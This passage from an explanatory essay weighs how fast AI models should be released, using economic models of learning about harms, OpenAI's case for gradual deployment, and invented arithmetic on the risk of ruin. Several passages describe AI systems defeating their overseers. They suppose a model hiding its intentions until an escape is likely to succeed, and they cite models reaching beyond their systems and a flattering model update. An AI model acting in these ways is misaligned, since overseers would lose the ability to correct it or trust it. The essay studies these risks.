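Critics of the ruin argument can reply that the world survived every AI incident found in 2026, and that developers changed their practices afterwards. Besides training the new classifier, Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards, and began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate how severe these are. It also promised the US government earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security. Taleb and colleagues hope that a local failure will lead to similar changes.

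The reply is good evidence that developers can learn from failures that they notice and survive. It is weak evidence about ruin, because the number of incidents is small. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, n independent incidents without ruin are still compatible with a chance of ruin in each as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten incidents this comes to about 26%. The real chance was almost certainly far lower, but we can conclude that only from the details of each incident, such as what the model could do and what obstacles it faced. The Fable 5 case is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether there had been a serious danger.

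The record also contains only the incidents that somebody found, and it could not include one that ended in the ruin of humanity, because nobody would be compiling it afterwards. Later incidents may differ from those of 2026, since they may involve more capable models with access to more systems. People who fear ruin can misread the record too. An incident that safeguards stopped early may show that the safeguards work, and imagining a worse ending doesn't make it a near-disaster.

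The changes that followed also cover only some models. Anthropic's new classifier runs on computers that Anthropic controls, so the company could apply it to every Fable 5 user at once. Nobody can do that for the copies of open models that people already run, including models that can find the same flaws.

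## How fast release should go when harms are learned through use

Some harms come to light only when people use a model. If a developer holds the model back, it delays both the benefits and the discovery of faults, but if it releases the model quickly, it may find a fault too late to repair the damage. Economists have formally modeled this choice for how fast a society should adopt AI or a firm should scale it up, so applying their results to the release of one model version is an inference.

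### When time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, because a more capable system does more harm when misused.

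Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that it is, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. As long as nothing happens, μ falls:

rate of change of μ = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's illustration, μ, the probability that a disaster is coming, starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so λ, the yearly arrival rate, is 0.05. μ falls to about 13% after 10 years without a disaster, 8% after 20 years, and 3% after 40.

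A planner acting for society as a whole should let a sector switch when

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × K

where η is the probability that the sector couldn't switch back after a disaster, and K is everything society would then lose by being stuck with the harmful technology there. Early on, μ is high and the gain is small, so few sectors qualify. As quiet years pass, more of them do, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. The best path is therefore gradual and typically convex, which means that adoption starts slowly and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely.

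Acemoglu and Lensman suppose that half the sectors couldn't switch back to the old technology and that the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher. The faster-improving technology spreads more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

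The direction of this result is more reliable than the number of decades. In the illustration, the new technology starts out no more productive than the old, so part of the wait is unrelated to danger. If it were twice as productive from the start and grew 0.6 points faster, then under the same formula about a quarter of sectors would switch immediately and all of them within about 23 years. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the right values are.

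The result also depends heavily on η. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better. η depends on whether users can work without the model, so it doesn't fall to zero just because a provider can withdraw a hosted model in a day. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

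At the other extreme, if K is infinite, no gain justifies switching while μ, λ and η are above zero. Taleb and colleagues apply this rule to ruin. Acemoglu and Lensman assume finite damage, so their case for going slowly concerns mistakes that do great damage but that the economy survives.

In this model, unregulated firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might be among the first to switch because disinformation is profitable for it, even if it is disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax slows all firms without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors can adopt freely and the others must wait until a set date. This is a staged release by field of use. It requires a regulator who knows roughly where the technology would do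 the most harm, which is easier for known misuses than for an undiscovered fault.

### When only use reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harms at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. Their reason is that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite assumption, that society learns about harms only by adopting the technology.

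His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1. Full adoption brings a benefit b, but if AI turns out to be harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner starts with a probability μ that AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period is x itself, so zero adoption teaches nothing and full adoption settles the question. If no harm appears, the probability that AI is harmful falls to

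μ(1 − x) / (1 − μx)

Suppose the planner can reverse adoption after the first period. Full adoption is then worth trying if

b − μd + D(1 − μ)b > 0

where D is the weight the planner gives to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The third is the value of continuing if AI proves safe, and it can outweigh an expected loss at the start.

The table shows results from Gans's model with invented numbers. The benefit is 1, the damage is 5 and D is 0.9. The last three columns give the best level of adoption in the first period.

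| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 22% | None | 100% | 44% |
| 30% | None | 100% | None |

In the 30% row, the planner expects to lose 0.5 in the first period but to gain 0.63 from the second, so full adoption is worthwhile if it is reversible. If it is irreversible, the planner can't escape the damage after bad news and does better not to adopt.

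Learning through use clearly favours fast release only when adoption can be reversed. When it can't, a planner who expects AI to pay off should hold back some adoption, and one who is slightly pessimistic should allow some. Gans concludes that a pause isn't necessarily the cautious choice, because it can also delay the discovery of harm. He disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about how society learns, but their conclusions are closer than their opposing headlines suggest, since both analyses recommend that an optimist start below full scale when adoption is irreversible.

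Which assumption fits depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products that behave much the same outside the laboratory, such as medicines and building materials, but less well where people change their behaviour in response. In schools, generative AI might demotivate students at first and later give them personal tuition, so a short test could block a useful tool. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once it is widely used.

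### How much use is enough

Gans links the chance of discovering a harm to the share of people who have adopted the technology. This greatly understates what a small stage can reveal about some faults. Suppose a fault quickly harms one user in 100,000. A release to 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would reach 12 million people and harm about 120 of them. If someone is counting those cases, releasing to the other 99% would teach the developer almost nothing more about the fault.

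With the invented numbers from the table, a stage of 1% adoption can be worth more than full adoption if it reveals almost for certain whether AI is harmful.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Can people go back? | Value of full adoption at once | Value of a small stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Yes | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| 15% | No | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 30% | Yes | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 30% | No | −0.95 | 0.63 |

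Starting small is better in every row except the first, where people can go back and AI was likely to be beneficial anyway. So even if developers can only learn about harms through use, they don't have to release a model to everyone to do it.

Gans's assumption is closer to the truth for a threshold harm, which a small release stage hardly reveals. But learning about such a harm through use requires exposing much of the population to it, and the lesson helps only if the damage can still be undone. If the harm is ruinous, there is no second period in which the planner can apply the lesson.

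Gans also recommends that governments fund kinds of AI that the market neglects, so that they have an alternative when they need one. These alternatives would play a role similar to that of the reserve seed that helped corn recover. By the time a harm appears, one kind of AI may be so far developed that switching to another is very hard. Gans cites nuclear power, where military needs rather than safety shaped the early choice of reactor.

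A firm can have its own reasons to start small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can deploy AI immediately, run a limited pilot or wait for better technology. With a pilot, the company gives up some immediate value but learns how AI fits its work. If that knowledge is valuable enough, the company does best to pilot early and commit late. But the model counts only the company's own gains and losses. A pilot may show whether a tool saves the company money but end before it can show whether the tool harms customers.

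### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator does, and it may want to go further than is good for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, find that when the regulator can't predict what the developer will learn or how quickly, a fixed fee combined with a hard limit on the technology's scale protects society best in the worst case.

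Below the limit, the developer faces no added penalty for going further, so the rule doesn't distort its response to bad news. The developer is more eager to continue than the regulator, so any news bad enough to make the developer stop would have made the regulator stop too. At the limit, the developer must stop, however good its own news is.

The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. As time passes without a disaster, a developer may become just confident enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same belief would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this natural where harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic or a market crash. Without a hard limit, the worst outcome for society in their model can be arbitrarily bad.

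*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, combines the two kinds of learning, so that society learns both as the technology grows and as time passes. Growing the technology risks an irreversible step, while waiting postpones the benefits. Some facts may emerge only with both growth and time, such as a side effect that appears after many people have used a technology for years.

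Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows so far, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, whatever the developer privately learns, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had been in control, and that no other rule guarantees more. A developer that goes slower than the cap does so because it sees a benefit in waiting for more information, and society shares that benefit.

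They also prove that this is the only such rule the regulator would always have reason to follow. This matters because a developer has little reason to respect a limit it expects the regulator to abandon. In their account, going slowly also gives people time to write laws and find technical remedies before the technology grows further.

Staged release could follow the same pattern. A regulator could cap a new version at 1% of users, then at 5% and 20%, and raise the cap only when its own evidence supported the next step. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, developers decide whether the risk is acceptable. Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof doesn't establish the right percentages, and they leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. The regulator in their proof also weighs finite losses against gains, so the proof doesn't show that a release below the cap carries no risk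 of ruin.

In the same paper, they say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The learning is a good reason, but the lack of significant harm is a weaker one where harms are rare and extreme, as their earlier paper helps to explain. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, three years without a disaster lower the probability of an eventual one only from 20% to about 18%.

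### The case for frequent small releases

OpenAI has argued since 2023 that releasing a series of gradually stronger models is safer than keeping them back. Its long-term goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition to AGI gives people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are relatively low. The company wanted to learn from weaker systems to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it hard to plan for safety without experience of real use.

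The crop paper's comparison of one large stone with many pebbles supports this argument if the risk of a release grows faster than the jump in ability. If the risk grew only in proportion to the jump, splitting the jump into smaller steps would not by itself reduce the total risk, although developers could still learn between steps.

OpenAI's argument also implies that holding models back makes the next jump larger. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently doubled roughly every four months. Suppose ability grows at that pace. People who get a new model every four months face a doubling each time. If a developer instead improves its models in private for two years and then releases the latest one, people face a 64-fold jump.

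The jump grows only if development continues during the wait. If the developer also stopped improving its models, people would face the same jump two years later, with more time to prepare. So the argument counts against secret progress but not slower progress. OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe and that developers may need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

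Frequent releases also don't automatically give society time to adapt. A school that revises its exams once a year can't adjust to a new model every month. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) remarks that daily life carried on much as before when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. This is some evidence that society can absorb a striking advance, but we would also expect it if few institutions yet depended on the technology.

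OpenAI's argument for gradual progress supports small steps in ability, but even a small step can reach hundreds of millions of people in two days, as the flattering GPT-4o update did. A developer could accept the argument in full and still try each new version on a few people first.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases its release policy on the view that the first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, and says this is why it was cautious with GPT-2. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might still restrict the model to trusted users or release only what the model had produced.

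Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Its account of GPT-2 does seem inconsistent with the facts, because OpenAI released that model in four sizes over nine months and studied its use between steps, much as it now recommends. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage also argued that the statement subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Taleb and colleagues want developers to establish safety first when the whole public is at risk. If critics instead have to prove danger first, small steps give little protection against harms that leave no evidence until late.

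### The first system that could defeat its overseers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that experience will not make each AI system safe in turn, because lessons from weak systems fail when applied to the first system able to defeat the people overseeing it. People can survive and correct mistakes made before that point but may not get a second chance afterward, so their methods have to work on the first critical try.

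If they are right, a long safe record proves little. If fifty systems have been released safely but none could have defeated its overseers, a system that could is still untested. Those fifty might also have behaved well only because misbehaviour would have failed, in which case their behaviour is a poor guide to what a stronger system would do.

OpenAI's view that progress is continuous, published before the book, suggests a reply. If ability grows in small steps, a system that could defeat its overseers nine times in ten will come after one that could do so only one time in ten. If the weaker system tries, people will probably catch it and learn what to fix. Those lessons would come from a system very similar to the dangerous one.

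This reply depends on weaker systems trying and failing. A system that can judge its own chances might not try until it is likely to succeed, and then the small steps would give no warning. The 2026 evaluations in which models reached outside computer systems partly support the reply, because those failures came while people could still stop the models. They don't show that every dangerous tendency will appear so early.

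A small improvement in ability can also have large consequences, just as one more failure can overwhelm hospitals that had been coping. A slightly better system could be the first to get past a safeguard that had stopped all earlier systems.

The size of the steps matters too. Suppose systems at a certain range of ability misbehave but usually fail, and progress crosses that range in three months. A developer that examines a new version every two months will see at least one system in the range, while one that examines a new version every six months has a 50% chance of seeing none. This supports small steps in development more than frequent public releases, because a developer can examine intermediate versions internally.

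OpenAI partly accepts the objection, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems. The two sides still disagree about how much those lessons will apply to later systems, and neither can test its answer directly until a system exists that could defeat its overseers.

### An invented example with fifty releases

Suppose each new release has a 2% chance of containing a ruinous fault, independently of the others. The chance of ruin over 50 releases is then about 64%. If every release first goes through an early stage that catches 80% of such faults before they can do ruinous damage, the risk per release falls to 0.4%, and the risk over 50 releases falls to about 18%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

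An 18% chance of ruin is still enormous, and it grows for as long as the releases continue. If the remaining risk also halves with every release, however, the sum is

0.4% + 0.2% + 0.1% + … = 0.8%

so the total stays under 1% no matter how many releases follow. In general, as long as no single release is certain to be ruinous, the chance of surviving an endless series stays above zero only if the risks add up to a finite number. Staging therefore satisfies the ruin argument only if the risk per release keeps falling fast enough, and even then the total has to be low enough to accept.

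| Risk per release | Chance of ruin over 50 releases | Chance of ruin if releases never stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, with no early stage | 64% | Certain |
| 0.4%, constant | 18% | Certain |
| 0.4%, falling by 1% each time | 15% | 33% |
| 0.4%, falling by 10% each time | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.4%, halving each time | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.4%, rising by 5% each time | 57% | Certain |

The changes are relative, so a 10% fall takes 0.4% to 0.36%. In the last row, the growing danger of more capable models cancels nearly all the benefit of staging. If the risk instead started at 2% and halved each time with no early stage, the total would be about 4%, compared with 18% from staging alone. A stage that only filters out faults is therefore worth less than one that also helps the developer learn to avoid them next time.

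The 80% catch rate may be too high. Early stages mostly catch faults that appear quickly and on a small scale, and a ruinous fault may well appear slowly and only at large scale. If the stage caught only 20% of ruinous faults, the risk per release would be 1.6% and the total over 50 releases about 55%, even if the stage caught nearly every ordinary fault.

The assumption that risk halves with each release is also very demanding. The risk would have to fall to about one in 128,000 by the tenth release and one in 131 million by the twentieth. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead expect little risk of ruin from the early releases and a great deal from the first system able to defeat its overseers. If they are right, an average over the early releases would greatly understate the risk from that later system.

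A clean record isn't enough to tell which pattern is right. Fifty releases without ruin are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of almost 6% in each. The Future Society counted almost two updates a month per developer. At that pace, fifty updates take little more than two years, though most of them probably add no ruinous risk of their own. A developer that claims its risk is falling needs other evidence, such as what each model can do, how many serious faults got past the early stage, and whether the barriers around the model have held.
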